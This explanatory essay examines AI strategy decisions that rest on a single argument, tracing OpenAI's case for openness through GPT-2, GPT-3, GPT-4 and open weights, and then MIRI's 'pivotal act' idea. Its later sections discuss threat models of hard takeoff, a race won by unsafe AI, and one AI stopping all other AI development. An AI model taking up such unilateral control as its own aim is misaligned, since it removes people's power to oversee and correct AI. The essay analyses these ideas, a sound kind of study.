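# AI strategy decisions that rested on a single argument, and how they turned out

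## What a single-argument decision is and how to judge one by its outcome

A single-argument decision is a major action whose stated justification is one chain of premises, so the case for it fails if any step is wrong. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 on the argument that AI is safest when nobody monopolises it, and OpenAI defended the 2022 release of its chatbot ChatGPT as a way of letting society adapt. Others have used a single argument to justify building the most capable models themselves, or planning for one decisive act by a safe machine. These people wrote down much of their reasoning, so outsiders can compare it with what happened. The comparison takes some care, because how a decision turned out does not always reflect how sound it was.

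Four terms recur in these arguments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary in strictness. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, together with their developers. Its boundary moves as the technology advances, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes this in its definition. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. Writers call it hard when it is sudden and slow when it takes years.

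### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two styles of reasoning in its 2014 *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. Sequence thinking means deciding by one model of the world. The decision-maker breaks the question into parts, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows from them together. Cluster thinking means looking at the choice from several perspectives, noting which action each one supports, and weighing those conclusions, with a limit on how much an uncertain perspective can count.

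The main difference is that cluster thinking limits the weight of any one argument, so a huge but doubtful number can't outweigh everything else. Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that funds research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the good each does per dollar, then reduces the space charity's figure for various doubts, by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn. Only one part in eight thousand remains, but the initial figure was so large that the space charity still wins. A cluster thinker considers the same facts and also calculates expected values, but counts the result as one shaky point in the space charity's favour. The vaccination charity wins because it seems better run, has expert opinion behind it and belongs to a class of charities with a good record.

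Anyone who acts directly on the result of sequence thinking makes a single-argument decision. But the definition concerns the justification people state, which may differ from how they actually decided. Karnofsky had sometimes seen intelligent cluster thinkers give only one, rather unconvincing reason when asked, and he suspected that some of them were really weighing many. A published chain of premises can therefore be a simplified summary of how someone reached a decision.

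His main warning about chains is that a single missing or badly estimated parameter can ruin them. His example is the economist Robin Hanson, who listed ten propositions that together favour signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Hanson gave each proposition a probability between 50% and 80%, which multiplies out to between one chance in a thousand and one in nine. The calculation is worthless if one of the ten deserved a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson overlooked an improbable condition. Such errors tend to favour unusual actions over familiar ones, because overlooked conditions and generous probabilities make a plan look better than it is.

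Karnofsky still wanted people to use chains of reasoning, and thought the world has too few of them. A chain makes its assumptions visible, so a critic can point to the link they doubt, whereas a hunch about what usually goes wrong is hard to write down and harder to argue with. Chains also lead to ideas that convention and expert opinion would have suppressed, because nothing in the method pulls the conclusion back towards the normal. And where people understand every link well, as in much of engineering, a long chain is safe. He advised using sequence thinking to find and examine ideas, and cluster thinking to choose between actions.

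Karnofsky allowed that starting an organisation on a promising but probably flawed idea can be worthwhile, provided that the organisation is good at testing and revising the idea and does not get in the way of better ones. By that standard, whether a laboratory founder's first argument was right matters less than whether anyone revised it when part of it proved wrong.

Several readers distrusted cluster thinking. Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, thought it looked very similar to rationalisation, in which a person who loses one argument produces another. Nick Beckstead, formerly of GiveWell, had the same worry about himself: with ten arguments for a view, he could dismiss the loss of any one. Robert Wiblin suggested that cluster thinking may err less often, but that its errors will come when one insight matters far more than all the others, which is when the stakes are highest.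 Karnofsky agreed with Toner that the difference is often hard to detect, but disagreed with Wiblin. Wiblin's point has some force, and will appeal to people who expect AI to transform or end civilisation, but high stakes don't fix an argument that depends on a false step.

### A worked example

Suppose a plan succeeds only if every premise in a chain is true, and each premise has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones hold. Success is worth +10, failure −5, and doing nothing 0. With n premises, the chance of success is 0.8ⁿ and the expected value is 10 × 0.8ⁿ − 5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

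| Premises | Chance that all hold | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | +2.68 |
| 4 | 41% | +1.14 |
| 5 | 33% | −0.08 |
| 6 | 26% | −1.07 |

Someone who has found four premises calculates that a plan has an expected value of +1.14 and goes ahead. If the plan also rests on a hidden premise, a claim that the argument needs but does not state, its true expected value is −0.08. The plan then makes things worse on average, even though the planner made no mistake about the four visible premises. A bad estimate can also make the expected value negative. With only four premises, it drops to just below zero if one of them has a probability of 0.65 instead of the planner's 0.8.

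These numbers put the plan close to breaking even, which happens when the chance of success is one in three. A much larger gain would keep the plan worthwhile even with a fifth premise. But if the possible loss were 10, equal to the gain, the plan would be worth −1.81 with only four premises. Claims about the size of the stakes therefore deserve as much scrutiny as the premises, because they determine how many premises the plan can depend on and still be worthwhile.

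The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of an error in the opposite direction, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. In August 2015 Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall. Once Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets stood at 74%. Yudkowsky identified three mistakes in this kind of reasoning. People multiply the probabilities they hold today, when they should estimate each later stage by supposing that the earlier ones have happened and considering what they would have learned from that. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. They are also reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95%, so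 anyone can push their estimate towards zero by adding stages.

Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Kaufman has a point, because multiplying the probabilities is valid and the trouble comes from the estimates people use. One surprising nomination is also weak evidence against forecasting in stages.

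Yudkowsky's corrections change the worked example a good deal. If the fifth premise is 95% likely given the first four, the five-premise plan is worth +0.84. If the plan has one chance in ten of succeeding some other way when a premise is false, it is worth +0.92. So to refute a plan, a critic who finds a hidden premise must also show that the plan needs it and that it is doubtful even if the rest of the argument is true.

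### Questions to ask of a decision

Five questions help to keep the quality of a decision apart from the luck that followed it.

1. Did the argument cause the decision, or did it justify a decision that people made for other reasons?
2. Which premises held, which failed, and which remain untested?
3. Did the predicted effect occur?
4. What effects followed that nobody had predicted?
5. What would have happened otherwise?

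Private papers are the best evidence of motive. OpenAI's founders argued in public for spreading AI widely, but *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a December 2015 message from Elon Musk telling Sam Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement is to attract top talent. A few weeks later their co-founder Ilya Sutskever defended sharing everything, for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) later quoted Sutskever's message but stopped just before those words. This doesn't make the argument insincere, since people can believe an argument and also find it useful, and in June 2015, well before there was an announcement to write, Altman had called a distributed future the one that seemed safest. A better test than sincerity is whether the decision-makers change course when a premise fails. If they don't, the decision probably didn't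 rest on that argument.

A premise held if events supported it, failed if events contradicted it, and is untested if they did neither. Many premises in AI strategy are untested because they are conditional. One example is the claim that in a hard takeoff, the first developer to get there would gain control of everything. No event can count for or against that claim until a hard takeoff happens.

A decision can fail even when nobody reasoned badly. In the worked example, each premise fails one time in five even though the planner has estimated everything correctly. Whether a failure was a misjudgment or bad luck depends on whether the evidence available at the time supported the estimate. Critics' objections from the time are especially useful for judging this, because if somebody pointed out a hidden premise before the decision, the decision-maker could have seen it too.

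If every stated premise holds but the predicted effect does not occur, an unstated premise was probably false. The effect can also occur for reasons unrelated to the argument. Karnofsky expected unpredicted effects to account for most of the impact of charitable giving, and he thought chains of reasoning were especially weak in such conditions because people using them rate an action by the outcomes they have listed. If the same is true of large decisions about AI, a decision can have every effect its proponents promised and still do more harm than good.

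The last question is what would have happened had the decision gone the other way. The worked example values doing nothing at zero, but in real cases nobody knows what doing nothing would have led to. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and judging the founding of a company requires a similar comparison. Suppose a rival will act if the planner holds back, and will do damage worth −2. Then even the five-premise plan, at −0.08, is the better choice. This reasoning is legitimate, but it is also convenient, because the person who wants to go ahead is often the one estimating what the rival would do.

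### What an outcome proves

People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. The students rated the decision +0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though they had the same information about the risk both times. Across 140 such pairs, they rated the successful version higher in 44% and the failed version higher in 9%.

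The original sample was very small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people and found a larger bias, 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Part of the increase may come from the design, because each person saw only one version, whereas many of the 1988 students remembered an earlier rating and repeated it. People who said that outcomes should not count still showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations.

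Hindsight bias is a separate error, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. People who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it would have seemed beforehand. Outcome bias distorts the verdict on a decision even when the probability is fixed, like the 8% in the heart case. Baron and Hershey expected the two biases to compound each other in real life. That could easily happen when people judge past AI decisions, because decision-makers seldom attached a probability to each premise and later judges must reconstruct one while knowing the result.

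A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a plan was good. In the worked example, the good plan, with four premises, fails 59% of the time, and the bad plan, with five, succeeds 33% of the time. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the plan in progress is the good one should be 56% confident after a success and 47% confident after a failure. Because the outcome changes that confidence so little, the premises need to be checked one by one.

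Results can still be fair evidence. Someone who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably take a bad result as a hint that the risk was high and that the decision-maker could see it. Baron and Hershey thought this inference most useful where decision-makers have a motive to deceive. AI developers know a great deal about their models that outsiders do not, so outsiders have some reason to be suspicious when a developer's decision turns out badly. If a developer releases many models on the same reasoning, the results together are much better evidence about that reasoning than the first result alone. Similarly, one card drawn from an unfamiliar deck reveals hardly anything about the share of red cards, but thirty draws give a good idea of it.

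### The trouble with famous cases

Careful judgement of each case does not make up for a poor choice of cases. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) examined the popular claim that controlling labour contributes to economic growth. Many scholars had reached this conclusion by studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew quickly and all repressed or co-opted organised labour. When Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries, including slow growers, the relationship disappeared. Differences in repression accounted for 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Governments in slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, but scholars trying to explain fast growth had not studied those countries.

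People remember decisions about AI for their effects, so the well-known ones are a sample selected for large effects. Even if every one of them rested on a single argument, that would not show that single arguments lead to large effects, or to bad ones. Testing either claim would also require looking at laboratories that closed quietly, plans that nobody carried out, and equally large decisions that people made for several reasons. Arguments that persuaded someone not to act are even harder to find, because they leave so little evidence.

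*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, extends the warning to researchers who only want to understand their own few cases. It also finds that critics of case studies get confused about which outcome is being studied and what the right comparison is. For AI strategy, the outcome could be how large a decision's effect was or whether it helped or hurt, and decisions become famous mostly for the size of their effects. A handful of famous decisions therefore cannot give a failure rate for single-argument decisions, but they can show how a particular link broke. As Geddes allows, they can also help explain differences among the chosen cases, provided at least one of the bets succeeded.

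## The argument that AI should be shared with everyone

When OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory on 11 December 2015, they argued that whoever controlled a very capable AI would have an enormous advantage over everybody else, so everybody should have it. Drafts, an interview and private emails from the same few weeks show that the founders qualified this argument among themselves from the start.

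### What the founders argued

In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) presented itself as a non-profit that could aim at a good outcome for everyone because it owed investors nothing. It promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. It hoped AI would be "an extension of individual human wills". The founders hardly explained why wide distribution would be safe, though they wrote that the damage human-level AI could do if built or used wrongly was as hard to imagine as the benefit.

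The drafts in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contain more of the reasoning. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on 8 December that spreading the technology would ensure that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated". Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a redraft an hour later that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The published statement used neither phrase, and it added a condition by saying that the founders wanted AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015) reproduced the statement that day in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely", which was the statement's only hint that sharing might have limits.

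Musk and Altman explained their reasoning more fully to the journalist Steven Levy, and the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quoted the central exchange in *Should AI Be Open?*. Asked to choose between many AIs and a small number, Musk said that "probably many is good". Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but thought this acceptable because everyone could use it, not only Google. Levy asked whether that would help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He added that if there were only one hugely powerful AI, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

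Altman also told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, which went further than his private plans. Three weeks earlier he had written to Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In June he had expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source and what to hold back.

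Put together, these documents give an argument with four premises.

1. The main danger from advanced AI is that one company or person will control it.
2. If many people have AIs of similar strength, they can check anyone who misuses one.
3. Publishing research puts AI capability into many hands.
4. If a technology proves too dangerous to share, the laboratory can stop sharing it in time.

By this argument, a laboratory that publishes its research makes the world safer. The argument depends mostly on the claim that people with AI would keep each other in check, because otherwise giving AI to everyone also gives it to people who would use it to do harm.

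### Objections to each premise

Alexander published his essay six days after the launch. He doubted that an AI monopoly would be bad enough to justify the risk of preventing it through openness. If AI progresses slowly and stays easy to control, he argued, a dominant AI company would resemble Microsoft, which people once feared but Apple and Google later outcompeted. Software is cheap to copy, and governments can regulate a company or break it up. A company could overpower a government only if its AI grew too quickly for the government to notice. But if that can happen and the AI still obeys its owner, Dr. Evil is a real threat, and nobody should make it worse by giving him research.

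This is probably the weakest part of the essay. Alexander relied on governments noticing and acting in time, which is as much an assumption as any the founders made, and he said little about a government that uses AI against its own citizens.

Alexander's main objection was stronger. He argued that the founders had skipped the question of whether anyone could control a very powerful AI. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing and so moves faster. The hope had been that the best researchers would all work for Dr. Good and give her a large enough lead to finish testing. But if Dr. Good publishes her results as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while she is still testing, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone. Alexander compared this to sending every household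 instructions for building a nuclear bomb from car parts, when a mistake by the builder would destroy a hemisphere.

The comparison depends on two assumptions that Alexander stated. The first is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond that of humans in about a month. The second is that AI is difficult to control and that controlling it requires preparation. He granted that if AI improved gradually, people would probably have many comparable systems and could adjust them as they went, and that OpenAI's approach made most sense in that case. The disagreement was therefore largely about the speed of takeoff, on which OpenAI took no position in its launch statement.

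In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) examined the claim that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same template could share a flaw and fail together. Open development makes this more likely, because laboratories that can reuse each other's code have less reason to write their own. A balance of power among AIs would not necessarily favour people either. Bostrom pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species alive at the time.

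He also described a case in which AIs would fail to keep one another in check even if each obeyed its owner. Suppose someone can cheaply engineer a destructive microbe, but protecting people against it remains extremely expensive. The more people who can make the microbe, the more likely it is that one of them will release it, no matter how many of the others mean well. Altman's comparison with ordinary crime works only where defence is about as easy as attack, and he gave Levy no reason to expect that of the technologies a superhuman AI might invent.

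Bostrom accepted that publishing research spreads capability, and saw a danger in that. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test once the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can absorb the delay, but one whose rivals have the same algorithms may have to choose between safety and staying in front. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

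Who gains from published research depends on what is scarce. Bostrom illustrated this with a deliberately simple model in which building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. After y years, a lone researcher has found a particular idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and a team of n has found it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). Their chances of having all k ideas are p^k and q^k, respectively.

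For a team of ten with ry at 0.1, p is about 9.5% and q about 63%. If everyone works in secret and the AI needs five ideas, the team has a 10% chance of success and the lone researcher about one in 128,000. If other people have already published four of the five, the chances become 63% and 9.5%. Publication cuts the team's advantage from a factor of about 13,000 to less than seven. The founders wanted this levelling effect, but if enough computing power is already available and the last idea sets off a hard takeoff, publication also makes it more likely that some small group will take control of the future.

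The founders' argument rests on the unstated assumption that ideas are the bottleneck. If computing power is scarce instead, publishing the ideas mostly helps whoever owns the computers. In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that AI was out of reach because "we lack key ideas", and that large clusters of computers were less important. By early 2017, according to OpenAI, its leaders had concluded that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year.

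Bostrom objected that the last premise defeats the purpose of the others. He thought early openness might well do little harm, because anything a laboratory published in 2016 would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered. A laboratory could then benefit from openness for years and close at the right moment. But openness was meant to prevent a monopoly over advanced AI, and a laboratory that can close whenever it likes gives nobody any assurance against one. He wrote that a reversible policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share.

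He also thought "openness" covered too many things to judge as one, so he separated openness about source code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He thought sharing safety methods was plainly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, which can build trust between competitors. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify a race. His worry about losing the option to pause applied mainly to science and code, and he considered data similar in many ways. The founders had promised to publish papers and code, which are the kinds of openness with the most doubtful long-term effects.

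### Sutskever's reply

One objection reached Musk directly. On 2 January 2016 he received an email saying that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem, that there were good arguments that open-sourcing it was actually very dangerous, and that he should read Alexander's essay. Early releases of the email hid the sender's name. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the copy from the 2026 trial between Musk and Altman, which identifies the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis had a stake in the question because he led the organisation that OpenAI's founders most wanted to counter. On the day of the launch, Altman had complained to Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. But the email added almost nothing to Alexander's argument, so the argument's merits don't depend on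 who sent the email.

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and their co-founder Greg Brockman. Sutskever answered within the hour. He accurately summarised Alexander's objection: if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He did not dispute either condition or estimate how likely they were. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI "after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

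With that, the founders had privately given up most of the argument they had published about three weeks earlier. If laboratories stop sharing science before AI becomes powerful, there will not be many powerful AIs in many hands to check a bad actor. Under Sutskever's plan, OpenAI would also have to possess the AI before it could share the benefits. One organisation would therefore control the technology for a time, as the founders had originally feared, and everyone else would have to trust it to share the benefits later.

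The reply is also a poor answer to Alexander. To close in time, the laboratory would have to see the moment coming, and in a hard takeoff there might be very little warning. If progress is slow enough for the laboratory to notice and close, Alexander's objection was less pressing anyway. The reply was only a short email written on a Saturday, but none of the founders' emails from the following months contains a better answer. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a fact-checker at Wired. He wrote that giving away research was best for now, that OpenAI might later hold back something dangerous, and that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep one bad actor in check. He was still offering the two ideas together and gave no sign that he saw a conflict between them.

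Sutskever's remark about recruitment suggests that the argument for sharing AI only partly drove OpenAI's decision. In November 2015, Brockman had similarly told Musk that the announcement mostly needed to appeal to researchers, or at least those OpenAI wanted to hire. Bostrom explained that openness helps a laboratory recruit because researchers build reputations by publishing, and the most capable young ones gain the most from it. A laboratory in search of talent therefore has a self-interested reason to be open.

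Musk's fear of concentrated power does look genuine. He had no audience to impress when he told Brockman, in a February 2016 email about salaries, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Fear of a monopoly probably led the founders to start a rival laboratory, which Altman had proposed in May 2015 as a way to develop advanced AI before Google. Their belief that publishing research would prevent the monopoly seems to have mattered much less. OpenAI would probably have published in its early years anyway, because its competitors did. Bostrom noted in 2016 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work and often released code.

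### Closing in stages

On an early web page about its mission, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but said it expected to create formal processes for withholding technology when there were safety concerns. Its next three language models show how it applied that rule.

GPT-2 was a program trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. *Better language models and their implications*, published by OpenAI in February 2019, announced that the company would release a paper and a much smaller model, but not the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. This threat came from many people having the technology, the reverse of the danger OpenAI had cited at its launch. OpenAI also admitted that it was unsure about the decision and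 that other researchers could reproduce the work.

OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in May, August and November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted this "staged release" in May, revising its earlier decision to withhold the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and some, including the start-up Hugging Face, had deliberately followed OpenAI's cautious approach.

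When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse and that people rated the model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, at 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale. By then others had released larger models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI hadn't seen anyone do it.

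The episode is modest evidence that a laboratory can delay the spread of a model by a few months, especially if others cooperate. It is much less clear whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of misuse after OpenAI released the smaller versions suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. The replications are more informative, because they showed that competent groups could build their own version once OpenAI had published the method, even while it withheld its model.

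When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and let customers send it text through an interface. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. The first was that selling access would pay for research. The second was that models of this size were so expensive to run that publishing one would mainly help large companies, whereas smaller businesses could afford to use an interface. The third was that OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the interface but could not recall a model once it was published.

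The point about running costs undermines the launch argument. In 2015 the founders treated publishing a technology as nearly the same as putting it in everyone's hands. Five years later OpenAI argued that more people would get to use a large model if it was not published. That is plausible, but people who use a model through an interface depend on its owner, who can change the terms or shut them out, so this kind of distribution does little to reduce concentrated control. The point about misuse also shows how far OpenAI had moved from Altman's answer to Levy. OpenAI now relied on its own power to exclude bad actors, while Altman had relied on everybody else's AIs.

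GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports test results and discusses safety but omits the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons. By Bostrom's classification, OpenAI had already closed access to the model itself with GPT-3. With GPT-4 it also closed the science and the data, but it kept publishing about capabilities and risks. Bostrom's analysis favours a similar mixture for the late stages of AI development.

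But OpenAI's reasons differed from Bostrom's. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent asked Sutskever about the decision the day after the release. Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". GPT-4 had been hard to make, and many companies wanted to do the same thing. This is hard to reconcile with the promise about private benefit. OpenAI might reply that commercial success pays for its mission, as it had argued in 2020, but that argument would justify almost any trade secret.

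When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing AI makes no sense if it is going to become unbelievably powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone in a few years. But he had written much the same to Musk in January 2016. If OpenAI had always planned to become less open, its secrecy about GPT-4 was part of the plan, and Sutskever had no error to admit. OpenAI took this position in 2024, when it argued against Musk that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI. Sutskever's admission is consistent with that position only if the error was in what the founders had told the public, such as Altman's assurance to Levy that everything would be available to everyone.

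Critics of the secrecy mostly argued that outsiders can find faults that a developer overlooks or would rather not see, a point Bostrom had counted in favour of openness. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people can't judge where a model will fail without knowing what went into it, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. Sutskever conceded that the point had merit and said OpenAI gave some research institutions access for that reason.

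Others returned to the founders' original fear of centralised power. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but shared this fear and wanted independent bodies to have more say. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, quotes Musk complaining that OpenAI, created as a counterweight to Google, had become a closed company "effectively controlled by Microsoft". Musk had once answered "Yup" to the reasoning for less openness, but had evidently forgotten it or no longer accepted it.

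### The return of open weights

Sutskever's forecast that everyone would soon see the folly of open-sourcing AI held for less than two years at his own company. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model with open weights, which anyone could download, run and modify. Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* reports that the success of DeepSeek's app caused technology shares to lose a trillion dollars in value. It also quotes Altman telling Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed.

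By April 2025 OpenAI was planning an open-weight model of its own. Altman had admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead (Fortune, 2025). Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, told Fortune that value was moving from the models to the applications built on them. An open model would let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want ChatGPT or its paid interface. In August OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and kept its strongest ones closed.

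The company gave competition as the main reason for closing GPT-4, and competition also seems to be the best explanation for its partial reopening. Between the two decisions, nobody at OpenAI produced new evidence that many AIs would keep each other in check. Safety was the leading reason only for GPT-2, the least capable of these systems. A commercial motive doesn't make either decision wrong, and both can be defended, since releasing a model behind the frontier is less risky than releasing one at the frontier. After 2019, OpenAI's rivals were a better guide to how open it would be than its launch statement.

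LLaMA, a language model made by Facebook's owner, Meta, leaked online a few weeks before GPT-4 appeared. Meta released the weights of later versions from July 2023, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. A company that changes its policy can't retrieve the weights people have already downloaded. Other developers also still release open-weight models. As of December 2026, the best of these are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed models.

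### How the premises have fared

Publishing research did spread capability, as predicted. Other groups rebuilt GPT-2 within six months, and today anyone with suitable hardware can run a model that would have been at the frontier not long ago. But the argument also rested on the unstated premise that ideas were the main constraint. That premise was wrong, and the few organisations that can pay for the largest training runs stay ahead of everyone who downloads the results.

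The premise that a laboratory can close in time held for OpenAI's own models, since it kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 to itself without difficulty. But Altman's bylaw was meant to protect humanity from a dangerous technology, which requires the rest of the field to close as well. The rest of the field did not close, so the premise failed for that purpose. This failure has not yet led to the harm Alexander feared, because no open model has caused a catastrophe.

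The claim that many AIs would restrain a bad actor has not been tested in the situation Altman and Brockman had in mind, where AIs of about equal strength face someone with a very powerful one. Open models trail closed ones by months, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the condition of equal strength is only partly met. OpenAI stopped relying on this claim by 2019, which suggests it had become less confident in the claim but is not evidence that the claim is false.

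Events also have not settled whether concentrated control is the main danger. Nobody has a monopoly on advanced AI, as the founders wanted. Wide distribution may have prevented one, or a monopoly may never have been likely. Either way, OpenAI's own publishing explains only a small part of this result, because its competitors were already publishing so much. The premise that monopoly is a greater danger than loss of control also remains untested, since neither has happened so far.

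Among the critics, Bostrom expected openness to tighten the race, and Altman has admitted that it did, at least in the case of DeepSeek. Whether a tight race will stop a leading developer from pausing when it most needs to is still untested. Alexander's hard takeoff has not occurred. Since 2015 AI has improved through a long series of intermediate models, and people could study each one before the next arrived. This resembles the gradual world in which he thought OpenAI's approach made most sense. But his argument concerned the step from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which could still be sudden even if progress up to that point is gradual.

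## The plan to end the danger with one decisive act

OpenAI's founders hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead thought that if humanity survives the arrival of very powerful AI, the most likely reason will be that one careful group built a safe AI first and used it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. People in the field call such a step a pivotal act. Nobody has attempted one, but the idea influenced what MIRI researched and what it kept secret. Much of the same reasoning underlies its current campaign for a worldwide halt to AI development.

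### What makes an act pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The word "pivotal" once covered catastrophes too, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for events that secure humanity's future or make a good outcome far more likely.

The definition of a pivotal act is strict because a long enough argument can make almost anything seem relevant to human survival. Someone who wants a grant for a paper on driverless trucks could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to avoid. But the paper would be one small input among many, and a pivotal act has to change the situation by itself. The entry compares AI research to dealing cards until an ace appears,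 where a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace is one that turns out badly. Raising the odds of a red ace from 10% to 90% would count as pivotal, but a gain of one percentage point, though very welcome, would be too small.

In one example of a decisive act, an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they can do decades or centuries of alignment research before anyone else builds a dangerous AI. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would not qualify because neither would solve the alignment problem.

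The concept appeals to people who want to build a limited AI. If one task is enough to make the world safe, developers only have to make the AI perform that task without doing anything terrible along the way. They don't have to give it a complete and correct set of human values. But the entry acknowledges that most tasks of this size seem to require general intelligence, and people don't know how to make an AI with general intelligence safe.

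### From a friendly AI to a limited one

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. By its own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. That goal rested on a single assumption, that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the group turned to the problem of making such an AI "friendly".

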